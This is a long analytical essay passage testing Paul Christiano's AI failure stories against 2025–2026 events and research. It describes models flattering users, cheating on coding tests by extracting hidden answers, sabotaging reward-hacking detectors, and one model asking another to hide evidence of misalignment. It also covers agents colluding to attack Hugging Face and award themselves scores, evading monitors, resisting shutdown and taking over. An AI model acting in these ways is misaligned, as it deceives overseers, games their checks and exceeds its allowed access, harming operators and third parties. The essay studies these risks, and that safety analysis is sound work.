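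OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, had clear signs of trouble by 27 April, and began restoring the old version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In it, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, since some people who enjoy flattery today will regret it later. But it still measures how people feel, and a model that flatters skilfully enough might do well on that too.

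This episode matches the opening steps of Christiano's story. A leading company trained a model on an easy measure, the model got better on the measure and worse at what the company wanted, and the company trusted the measure over its own experts. But the older signals had kept sycophancy under control until the company weakened them, so training could still serve a goal that is hard to measure. The failure also lasted only days, because users could see the flattery for themselves, as Dantzig could see the vinegar, and OpenAI had a good earlier version to go back to. If the model had learned to flatter people in ways they didn't notice, the figures would have been just as encouraging and no one would have complained.

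### Cheating on the test

Models learn to pass programming tests without doing the work, even though pass-or-fail tests should make software one of the easier places to measure success. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, examined what this does to a model. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding environments from the company's own production in which cheating was possible. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to do things the training had never rewarded. When asked to work on code meant to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this wider misbehaviour, though it still cheated.

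The researchers had made cheating more likely by describing it to the model in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces this result. It is still relevant to the argument between Ngo and Christiano about what a system carries over from its training tasks, because the model was rewarded for fooling the graders and learned more than tricks for particular tests.

By June 2026, cheating by AI models was making it harder to measure what they can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts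 it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the task's hidden tests.

Those attempts are hard to score. Suppose a model tries ten tasks of the same length, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and its time horizon must be shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the figure is 70 per cent. If the testers throw out the three cheating attempts, it is four out of seven, or 57 per cent. METR got the following results for the real model.

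| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. The lowest may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated, and the highest counts cheating as success. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the general trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. METR also noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

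METR nevertheless found the overt cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had caught and reported bad behaviour in its own monitoring, which suggested that it would also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR said it might become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. There was already some reason for this concern, since OpenAI reported that the model had tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean less cheating or better concealment, and METR wrote that outsiders can't tell which from a test before release without deep access to a company's internal systems.

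### Whether the gap is narrowing

Developers can train models on goals that have no ready score by rewarding them for satisfying a rubric, which is an expert's list of what a good answer should contain. For example, a doctor can list what a careful reply to a question about chest pain should mention, even when it is hard to find out what happened to the patient. To the extent that this works, it supports Baumann's view that the bias towards measurable goals is limited to a stage of the technology.

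However, rubrics work best where experts can recognise good work. They may help a lot with medical advice but very little with a policing system whose plans no expert can follow. A medical model can also learn to mention everything on the rubric without reasoning carefully about the patient, so someone still has to check for that.

OpenAI responded to the sycophantic update by giving expert judgement more weight. It committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when its tests and user trials looked good, and said it should value hands-on testing more. This addresses the decision that went wrong in April 2025, when the company overruled people who had sensed the problem. It is unclear how well the commitment will hold when a rival is about to release a more popular model, and the company's account doesn't cover this.

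On balance, it looks right that machine learning tends to favour measurable goals. Simple measures still produce behaviour that developers don't want, even at some of the world's best-equipped companies. But the cases from 2025 and 2026 don't show that machine learning has widened the gap between progress on measurable and unmeasurable goals, as Christiano predicted it would. A model could cheat more than its predecessors and also give much better advice. Showing that the gap has widened would require comparing progress on both kinds of goal, and progress on unmeasurable goals is by definition hard to track.

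### From one model to a whole society

ChatGPT is an unusual case because a single model had about as many weekly users as the European Union has people. When its training went wrong, the fault reached all those users' conversations within two days, whereas a fault in one police department's software would stay in one city. So evidence about a single model can be evidence about a society, if enough of the society uses it.

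But one company owned that model and could withdraw it in a day, and nobody's career or market share depended on keeping the flattering version. In Part I, people keep bad systems because the systems make money or raise the official figures, and because they eventually can't manage without them. A laboratory test of one model includes none of these pressures. Most of the mechanisms that Clarke proposed for making the loss permanent, such as lobbying and dependency, come from the people and institutions around the model.

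Such a test also can't show how systems in different institutions would affect each other. Ofer, a commenter on Clarke's post, imagined one AI advising a chief executive and another advising the regulator, each influencing the other in ways nobody could interpret. Shah thought this possible but not very likely, because developers will probably train AIs to communicate in ordinary language and behave in vaguely human ways. Ofer doubted that such systems could compete with ones that companies had optimized directly for profit or for the time users spend on a site. Measuring how often a particular model cheats won't settle this disagreement, because Shah and Ofer differ over which models companies will buy.

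A better test would compare institutions. If some police departments adopted a system trained to reduce reported crime and others didn't, researchers could survey residents in both sets of cities about the crimes they had suffered and whether they had reported them. The survey results would have to be kept out of the system's training and the police chiefs' performance targets. If reported crime fell much faster than crime measured by the survey, and the departments kept the system after learning this, the result would be evidence for Part I that no test of a single model could provide.

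## How influence-seeking systems fail together in Christiano's 2019 story

Part II of *What failure looks like* describes a kind of system that would really prevent crime if put in charge of policing, but only because good results bring it a bigger budget and wider powers. If they stopped doing so, it would stop producing them. Christiano calls such behaviour influence-seeking, and compares it to that of organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. A survey of crime victims would not expose this kind of system, though it could expose one that had only learned to lower the official figures. A Vox article took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Christiano replied that his central example was control of the military, and that he should probably change the word.

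### How training could select for influence

Training tries out a huge number of policies (ways of choosing what to do) and keeps refining those that score well. Suppose two candidate policies for running a city's police both understand the city in detail. Policy A's goal is to reduce burglaries. Policy B's goal is to keep running the police and eventually to run more than the police, and it understands that preventing burglaries is the way to achieve this. Both prevent burglaries and score well, so training does not favor A over B.

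Christiano didn't know how often training would find a policy like B. One reason to worry is that a system with almost any goal has some use for influence, while the goal its designers intended is a narrow target. But training changes a policy a little at a time, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from scheming. Its understanding of the goal may still be imperfect when it reaches that point, though, and then a little more influence-seeking would raise its score as much as a better understanding would. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

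John Maxwell, a commenter under *What failure looks like*, doubted this because an AI system playing a boat-racing game had collected power-ups, which it was rewarded for, instead of finishing the race. He argued that if pleasing the developers were the best way to get influence, the system should have raced properly so that they would leave it running. Christiano answered that he mostly worried that a tendency to seek influence would arise inside a system partly by chance, and that training would then keep it. He was less worried about systems working out that influence would help them reach an assigned goal. Jan Kulveit suggested in the same discussion that influence-seeking may take more computation than just doing the task, in which case developers could discourage it by penalising computation. He didn't know whether this would keep working as systems grew.

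### Why testing and policing might fail

People would naturally give more power to systems that seem nice and straightforward, so seeming that way is the best strategy for an influence-seeking system. If a city promotes policing systems that admit their mistakes, an honest system will admit the mistakes it knows about, while an influence-seeking one will work out which admissions impress the examiners. The influence-seeking system could easily get the better mark, so a careless test can be worse than having no test.

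Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system. These efforts work only while the suppressor understands more than the system it monitors. Once AI systems can outthink people, people have to automate the monitoring, and the automated monitors come from the same sort of training. The monitors may seek influence themselves, or the systems they monitor may find a way to compromise them.

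### The shock and what follows

At first, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful. They provide services, earn money for themselves and their owners, and give sensible advice so that more people will consult them. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company disappears with its money, or a police system starts seizing resources when someone catches it misbehaving and tries to shut it down. People broadly understand the danger but can't tell how big it is, and a remedy may be expensive, so they may wait for a clear warning. But if they have become good at stopping small failures, Christiano adds, they may never get a medium-sized one to serve as that warning.

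In Christiano's story, society eventually could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. He expects an unrecoverable failure to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. For example, if an attack shut down a country's automated ports, freight systems would face shortages unlike anything in their training and make bad decisions. Those decisions would create unfamiliar conditions for the systems supplying hospitals and shops, and these systems would start to fail too. Frightened people would make things worse.

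Christiano's account of this cascade combines two kinds of failure. Some systems malfunction because the world no longer resembles the one they were trained in, and these systems may have no bad motives. Influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they now have more to gain from what they will control after the collapse than from staying on good terms with existing institutions. Malfunctions spread from system to system, but influence-seeking systems can turn on those institutions independently, since each can detect that good behaviour no longer helps it gain influence.

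The catastrophe can also happen without visible destruction. As armies, police forces and government offices automate, their leaders control them only through a complicated system of machines. One day a general gives an order and nothing happens. The government panics and tries to respond forcefully, but its new orders have to go through the same machines. In his exchange with Shulman about robot armies, Christiano agreed that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement, but he maintained that the scene of the ignored order was basically accurate. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, could imagine a takeover that relied mostly on persuasion and hardly needed an army.

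### Many systems, or one fault in many copies

Correcting one influence-seeking system before the shock would change very little. If people corrected all of them, society would still be open to cascading malfunctions, but people could rebuild afterwards. Christiano says the key difference from an ordinary accident or conflict is that powerful influence-seeking systems remain at the end and people probably can't get rid of them. Part II therefore depends on individual systems being misaligned, more clearly than Part I does. Zack M. Davis described Part II as the classic treacherous turn carried out piecemeal, in different systems across society. The systems can win because there are many of them, even though none has a decisive strategic advantage.

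In one passage, Christiano writes that the danger exists even if the reasoning is spread across an economy and the "training" consists of engineers tinkering with an automated company to make it perform better. This suggests that such a company could seek influence even if every system inside it did what its operator wanted. The idea is close to Critch's later account of competition, but Christiano didn't develop it.

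Recent research helps distinguish a repeated fault from a failure that spreads. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, calls the repeated kind monoculture collapse in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Agents built on the same model can fail on the same input without ever communicating, whereas in conformity bias they influence one another into error. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures that begin when one agent makes an error and another accepts it as valid. The two kinds of failure can combine, because agents that share a model also share blind spots and are less likely to catch each other's errors.

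Averaging forecasts can help less when the forecasters share a model. Suppose N forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging their forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasts would. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.7 among copies of one small language model that were betting on the answers to two-choice questions. By the formula, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and so are a thousand, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ. The ten-copy market answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly, no better than the 70.2 per cent that a single copy achieved alone.

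Part of the correlation came from training models to give answers people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Pairing different models lowered it to about 0.4, which made ten forecasters equivalent to roughly 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues did not test very large models, and their use of questions about common misconceptions may have exaggerated the correlation.

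Buying AI systems from several companies may not do much to prevent them from failing together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models. Shared errors would weaken the automated immune system in Christiano's story, because a monitor with the same blind spots as the system it watches will tend to approve that system's mistakes, and its approval will look like independent confirmation.

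The closest thing to a correlated automation failure in this research occurred in a simulated stock market. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language models. When the models had accurate information about the stock's value, they kept its price closer to that value, and the price was more accurate when there were more of them. The researchers then gave every model, in every round, eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In markets made up only of language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

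In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, even after accounting for how they responded to mispricing. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The market result is less surprising because the comments told the traders to use the lower valuation and each simulated market contained only one kind of model. It still shows that agents that steady a system in normal times can destabilise it when they share a false belief. The experiments support Christiano's claim that automated systems could malfunction together. Because none of the traders sought influence, the experiments have little bearing on whether such systems would jointly betray people.

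### Why the strongest systems would risk a catastrophe

In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Richard Ngo said he saw no motive for influence-seeking systems to betray humans. He argued that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police each other and strengthen the safeguards. He compared this to every national leader launching a coup at once. The world might be unable to recover, but the leaders have no way to commit themselves to such a plan, so it isn't likely.

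Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, replied that the systems might gain influence faster or more safely through a catastrophe than by continuing to obey the rules. They might expect people to organise eventually and take their influence back. They might also expect to seize human property in the confusion, or to receive extra powers from people desperate for help. They wouldn't need a pact, since many military commanders in China's warlord era became warlords at about the same time without especially strong coordination. Dai thought that today's leaders, particularly in rich democracies, refrain from coups mostly because nothing they could do afterwards would be better than using the power they already have.

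Dai's example is a good answer to the point about pacts, because when central authority fails, every commander can see it and has a reason to act before the others do. The example is weaker evidence that powerful actors would cause the collapse. Christiano's story doesn't strictly require them to cause it, since the initial shock can be an earthquake or somebody else's war, but it does require the influential systems to prefer exploiting the shock to containing it.

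Ngo replied that everything depended on whether enough systems would coordinate against the ones that opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Dai expected systems to cross that threshold sooner or later if alignment remained unsolved. He added that if they stayed peaceful only because they expected to end up with nearly everything anyway, the outcome would be almost as bad. Ngo said he was mostly questioning whether things would go wrong in this particular way. When he reread the post about a year later, he found it too vague for him to judge which shocks people could recover from, or whether AI systems would need control of armies or only of basic infrastructure. He lowered his confidence in the scenario.

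### The objection from the economics of delegation

Robin Hanson thought economists had already studied this kind of problem and found it manageable. In economics, an agent is someone you pay to act for you. Agents can sometimes earn more than they would need to take the job, because you can't see everything they know and do. Economists call the excess an agency rent. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) argued that such losses should grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If delegating a task worth 100 loses you 10, delegating work worth 200 should lose you about 20, and you still come out ahead. Hanson thought Christiano could be right only if the losses grew so quickly that better agents left people catastrophically worse off.

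Hanson knew of nothing in the research to support that. Economists usually assume perfectly rational agents, and their models still tend to produce modest rents. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable ones. He argued that anyone who thought AI was different had to make the case, and added that even a severe problem might not be worth working on before people knew the details.

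Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his story implied enormous rents, and he said it didn't. Ordinary rents would gradually make AI systems rich, and people would also become richer in absolute terms, much as Americans gain from a rising China. The harm would come from people's shrinking share of influence, and above all from a possible conflict with their new AI rivals. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who spends her wages on a gun and later shoots her employer. The shooting is terrible for the employer, but it wouldn't appear as an agency rent in any model of how hard she works.

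Carlier and Davidson also doubted that the existing models apply. They searched extensively and talked to several specialists, but found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent. Small changes in assumptions can alter a model's conclusions, and most models assume that someone can enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong had argued that institutions might be unable to enforce contracts on advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson thought people would promptly notice this and stop using the systems. That response is weak against Part II, where the systems do as agreed until a crisis in which nobody can enforce anything.

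Hanson's challenge does expose a gap in the story, because it is less clear how AI systems would become influential if they earned almost no rents. Carlier and Davidson pointed out that competition might keep rents low, since AI systems are easy to copy and an employer could hold an auction among identical agents. In the comments on their review, they withdrew a claim that rents were inevitable and said only that AI agents could earn some. But an auction keeps rents low only if the copies bid against each other. A system can also become influential without earning anything, because a system that operates a power station has some control over it, regardless of who owns it.

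### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents worked together against their operator's wishes. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of them on cybersecurity tasks, many of which were impossible to complete in the intended way. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR and Redwood Research. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

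They seem to have done it mainly to learn how OpenAI would score them. The investigators had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in information about the scorer. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they wanted to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, no such check existed.

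The agents were chasing a score, as in Part I of Christiano's story and like the models that cheat on programming tests. Many of them showed an interest in gaining access and credentials, but this seems to have been mostly a means to that end. They did not spend years behaving well while waiting for society to become vulnerable. They thought a lot about evading automated checks but seldom about deceiving people.

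Their joint behaviour looks more like Part II. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, so a single fault repeated in each copy would be expected to produce similar behaviour in similar circumstances. But the agents also influenced one another. After one of them reported a breakthrough, participation among those in contact rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Together they achieved things that Wijk and colleagues thought even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. The auction that might keep agency rents low would work poorly with agents like these, because some of them knowingly risked failing their own tasks to get information for their "peers".

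This seems to strengthen Dai's claim that systems can turn on their operators without binding agreements. Ngo's claim that the most influential systems would keep order remains untested, since agents with impossible tasks had little to lose. Still, hardly any of them tried to keep order. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators describe only one that refused to take part, because it judged the activity malicious. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

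The investigation itself ran into the same problem as the automated immune system. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. It often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have.

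Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. A commenter suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and found communication and concealment useful. That explains most of what happened, but not why some agents gave up their own chances in order to help others. An OpenAI researcher suggested that this might be because training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, but the investigators didn't pursue that explanation.

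The attack was also far from unrecoverable. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running simultaneously, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The attack was the sort of medium-sized warning that Christiano feared people might never get. Cotra wasn't sure there would be another warning as clear, because later agents might hide their tracks better and companies might cover up the problem.

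## How oversight fails in Christiano's 2021 story

In Part I of the 2019 story, the policing system goes wrong partly because people choose poor measures and repair them too slowly. On 7 April 2021 Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which people do much better. They notice when AI systems cheat, and each time they build a check that would have caught the cheating, but they still lose control.

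Christiano's story differs from his best guess in that alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He placed it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these, which amounts to a chance of about 10 to 20 per cent that alignment would be at least that hard, and the same chance that society would be at least that competent or the outcome at least that bad. If the three were independent, the chance of all three would be between 0.1 and 0.8 per cent. They aren't independent, since hard alignment makes a bad outcome more likely and a competent society makes it less likely, but the story is clearly far from a forecast. It is more useful as a test of how much good monitoring can help a society that never learns to align its systems.

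### An economy that people judge by results

Machine learning first takes over factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Automated funds choose investments using AI-generated forecasts and audits, and defence contractors use AI to design drones. People still understand what is happening at this stage, and many are getting rich. American defence officials are frightened because nobody knows what a war would now look like, but their main concern is keeping the American boom as fast as China's, since falling even a few years behind might make the United States irrelevant.

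Before long, people can't tell why one factory design is better than another, so they have to train systems by judging their results instead of their plans. Shareholders get their money, customers like the products, and American cities survive the war games.

Then some systems cheat. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to falsely report excellent earnings. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy corrupts the communications coming out of it, so that everything looks fine.

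People fix these problems by waiting longer before they finalize a system's score and by checking its work in more ways. Suppose the adviser earns 10 points when the client's balance rises and loses 100 if the investment later turns out to be a fraud. Choosing a Ponzi scheme now raises the adviser's expected score only if the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. The penalty is a strong deterrent while most frauds are discovered, but the scoring still rewards an adviser that can pick a fraud nobody will ever discover.

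Society therefore works hard to discover problems. It audits the auditors, watches cities by satellite and puts cameras in auditors' offices in case someone threatens them. If an attacker corrupts the link to one camera, a hundred others can record it. The systems learn that things must look good today and still raise no suspicion next year.

### When people can check only by asking another machine

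Factories mostly make parts for other factories. Chief executives can talk about their companies only because AI assistants supply the talking points. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Life is also good, with beautiful new homes and better health. When untraceable drones threaten theft, kidnapping and extortion, governments respond with surveillance and bookkeeping that make somebody answerable for each attack. People can tell that this works because they are safe, but they don't know how.

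By now AI systems have built most of the sensors and the network that carries their data, so people have to ask another AI system whether a factory makes widgets or weapons. At first people can understand and act on warnings from AI watchdogs, but later they can't tell real warnings from bogus ones. An ordinary auditor reports no problem. One trained to be more sceptical always reports a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand, and eventually people stop listening.

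The tools for detecting trouble then fail, and no report shows the failure. AI systems insert security flaws into some sensors, destroy others, seize data centres and permanently replace the training data with good news. They stop or kill anyone who would intervene. In the comments, Christiano said the systems would most likely either kill people incidentally while taking over the sensors or spend a negligible share of their resources on keeping people alive and happy, but powerless.

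One commenter thought the story would read about the same with the complex financial products that preceded the 2007–2008 crisis in place of the AI. The comparison works well for the boom, when people make money from things they don't understand. But everyone found out about that crisis because the losses reached people's accounts, whereas in Christiano's ending the accounts would still look fine.

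### Outer and inner alignment

The word "outer" in the title comes from a common division of the alignment problem. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that rewards what the designers want. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective rather than another goal that happened to score well. The policing system that hides burglaries to lower the crime figures is a failure of outer alignment, and an influence-seeking system is a failure of inner alignment. The later essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* still puts outer alignment first among the reasons alignment might be difficult.

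Inner alignment is a surprisingly small problem in the 2021 story. The systems keep aiming for what training rewarded, which is an outcome that people will judge good in hindsight using all their sensors. Some readers thought such systems would have to be rather stupid, mistaking a measurement for the thing measured. Christiano replied that they understand the difference perfectly well. He counted every system in the story as misaligned, because each knowingly does things its operator wouldn't want.

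He also considered this tidy generalisation one of the least realistic parts of the story, and described two alternatives. A system that cared only about its own training score would need to seize only the computers that record the score. A system that sought influence, like those in Part II, would only have to prevent people from taking its resources back. Failure would usually come earlier in both cases because neither system would have to fool every camera in the world, and adding cameras would do much less to prevent that failure.

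### Why no inspector exposes the others

Corrupting the world's sensors takes a lot of preparation, and many of the AI systems that could notice it are inspectors. A reader asked why one of them couldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano agreed that it could if people were able to follow the demonstration. His ending therefore requires plans that don't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. Such a plan might depend on tiny machines behaving in complicated ways, or on new AI systems designed by other AI systems. Testing it by experiment or simulation might take far too many resources without leaps of intuition that only machines can make.

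A scoring rule shows why an inspector's warnings would stop being informative once people can't follow its evidence. Suppose the inspector earns 9 points for a warning that people confirm and loses 1 point for a warning they reject, so a warning is worth giving if the chance of confirmation is above 10 per cent. While people can follow the evidence, they might confirm 80 per cent of true warnings and 2 per cent of false ones, and the inspector does best by being honest. Once they can't follow it, they might confirm 15 per cent of both kinds, and the inspector does best by always raising the alarm. If people raise the penalty to 3 points, it does best by never raising the alarm. No combination of reward and penalty will make honesty the best strategy again, because people are no more likely to confirm a true warning than a false one.

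That answer assumes that the whole plan is incomprehensible, but an inspector might need to prove only one step of it. For example, an inspector could easily demonstrate a deliberate flaw in a camera by using it to make the camera show a false picture. People might fix every such flaw and be left with the ones nobody can demonstrate, but by then they would have found a great many flaws, and someone ought to ask who was putting them there. Christiano admitted that this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual expectation. He thought people would probably have time to use AI to solve alignment, or to change course in some other way, before events became so hard to understand.

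Another commenter doubted that things would get so hard to understand. They argued that somebody understands each layer of today's complicated products, and that owners of an automated mine would still have reports on what each design achieves for its cost. A hidden weapon would also be expensive, since a machine gun inside a car's steering wheel adds weight and earns the designer nothing. The commenter thought an AI designer was more likely to remove part of the frame that no crash test needed, and people would then die in other kinds of crash. Christiano called the issue of how well people would understand "the key question", but understanding based on reports about outcomes was exactly what scared him. He worried that efforts to reduce near misses might just turn them into full-blown catastrophes.

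Christiano said the AI systems in the story fight all the time in ordinary ways, though they may look like a single team. For instance, the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King compete for customers. They can't both win the same customer, but they can both report record sales if the figures are false. Christiano expected AI systems to drift towards outcomes in which people are deluded, because many of the systems would prefer such outcomes. He had no strong view on whether they would need to coordinate explicitly.

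### Persuasion and AI-assisted research

Wei Dai thought something else would probably go wrong first, and asked what would stop nations, political factions and individuals from driving one another insane with AI-powered propaganda. Christiano answered that the AI in the story is aligned enough to defend people against it. Automated systems analyze each message before the recipient sees it and report what effect the sender intends. If an attacker can predict that a message will push somebody into a mistake, an equally capable defender can predict it too. Senders may also have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so unsuccessful attacks cost them something.

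Dai then described an attacker whose AI holds a seemingly normal conversation about ethics, perhaps over a very long time, and gradually steers it to a chosen conclusion. To stop this, the defender would have to recognise a philosophical error, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Christiano thought the defender would notice errors that kept pushing in the same direction. He also hoped people could postpone hard moral questions until the dangerous period was over. He said the problem might be too hard for civilization to cope with, though it didn't seem particularly hard in principle.

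Christiano's answer is convincing for threats and frauds, because the victims usually realise later what happened. It is weaker against the kind of persuasion Dai had in mind. The assistants in this story avoid whatever their users will object to in hindsight, but a person talked into a new moral view may never object.

Dai also asked why safety researchers in the story don't use AI to improve alignment, for example by having AI advisers criticise each other's proposals. Christiano said that they do, and that the systems in the story come from methods like this or better ones. He had assumed that these methods weren't enough. He thought there was a reasonable chance that alignment wasn't very tractable, in which case research done years in advance would be unlikely to solve it either. For this failure, he thought the easiest solution might be an international agreement to stop development,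 which AI negotiators could help to arrange.

### A second reason for silence

Two years later, Christiano gave a different account of why the monitors might not help. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), AI systems do most of the work of detecting and correcting bad behaviour by other AI systems. If only one misbehaves, the rest can stop it or alert people. But each system's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. It behaves well if it expects them to keep people in control, because rebellion would be hopeless, but if it expects them to rebel, it can join in without fear of being stopped.

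He compared this to a human revolt or coup, where both obedience and revolt can sustain themselves. A shock such as a war could tip society from obedience into revolt, as in Part II. The danger also depends on how many systems a takeover needs. In a society with 100 AI systems, five rebels would persuade no others to join if overpowering people took 90 systems, but they might persuade another five if it took only ten.

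In this account, oversight can fail even when the plans are understandable, because an inspector with clear evidence might keep quiet in the hope of being on the winning side. But the account requires a stronger assumption about the inspectors' motives, that all or nearly all of the most capable systems have something to gain from a takeover. This is plausible only if they share a flaw from their training.

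Christiano also explained how penalties could make such a flaw worse. He described a scale of cheating that runs from flattering the evaluator, through breaking the tests of its code, faking logs or compromising a server so that nobody can investigate, to AI systems disempowering everyone who could ever lower their scores. When people penalise a small cheat, the system may learn not to cheat, or to cheat only when nobody will be able to penalise it. Christiano said it was very unclear which of these a system would learn. He put the probability of these outcomes in the tens of per cent, and expected that if the danger was real, there was a very good chance of fairly compelling demonstrations in the laboratory.

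### Christiano's view in 2026

By November 2026, Christiano was much more alarmed. He had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, but he spoke for himself when he gave that year's Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series on AI safety. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives his opening claim as "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He also believed by then that models penalised for cheating do sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, which was the worse of the two lessons he had described in 2023.

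Christiano cited the July attack on Hugging Face as part of his evidence. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he told the audience that within a week the agents had effectively taken control of parts of OpenAI's internal system and begun to award themselves high scores. This resembles the end of the 2021 story on a tiny scale. It is even closer to the alternative in which a system cares only about its own score, because the agents targeted the system that scored them and did not need to deceive the whole world. Christiano warned that more ambitious systems would prefer everything people rely on to be hacked or manipulated.

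Christiano later described a society that responds less competently than the one in his 2021 story. In a lecture that Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said that an AI system resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. Ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, a government or a technology company. In 2021 he had already doubted that society would be as unified as in his story, and had suggested that someone write a messier one.

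In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano predicted that large parts of AI development would soon be extremely hard for people to follow, so developers would have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI. But he said in Toronto that nobody had shown that weaker models can supervise stronger ones effectively, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

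Christiano's largest revision concerns speed. In 2021 he guessed that getting from a somewhat strange world to the singularity would take between 3 and 30 years, and he centred his story on the fast end. *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (Patel, 2023), an interview, summarised Christiano's timelines as 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) gave his estimate as a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that things had moved "way faster than I anticipated".

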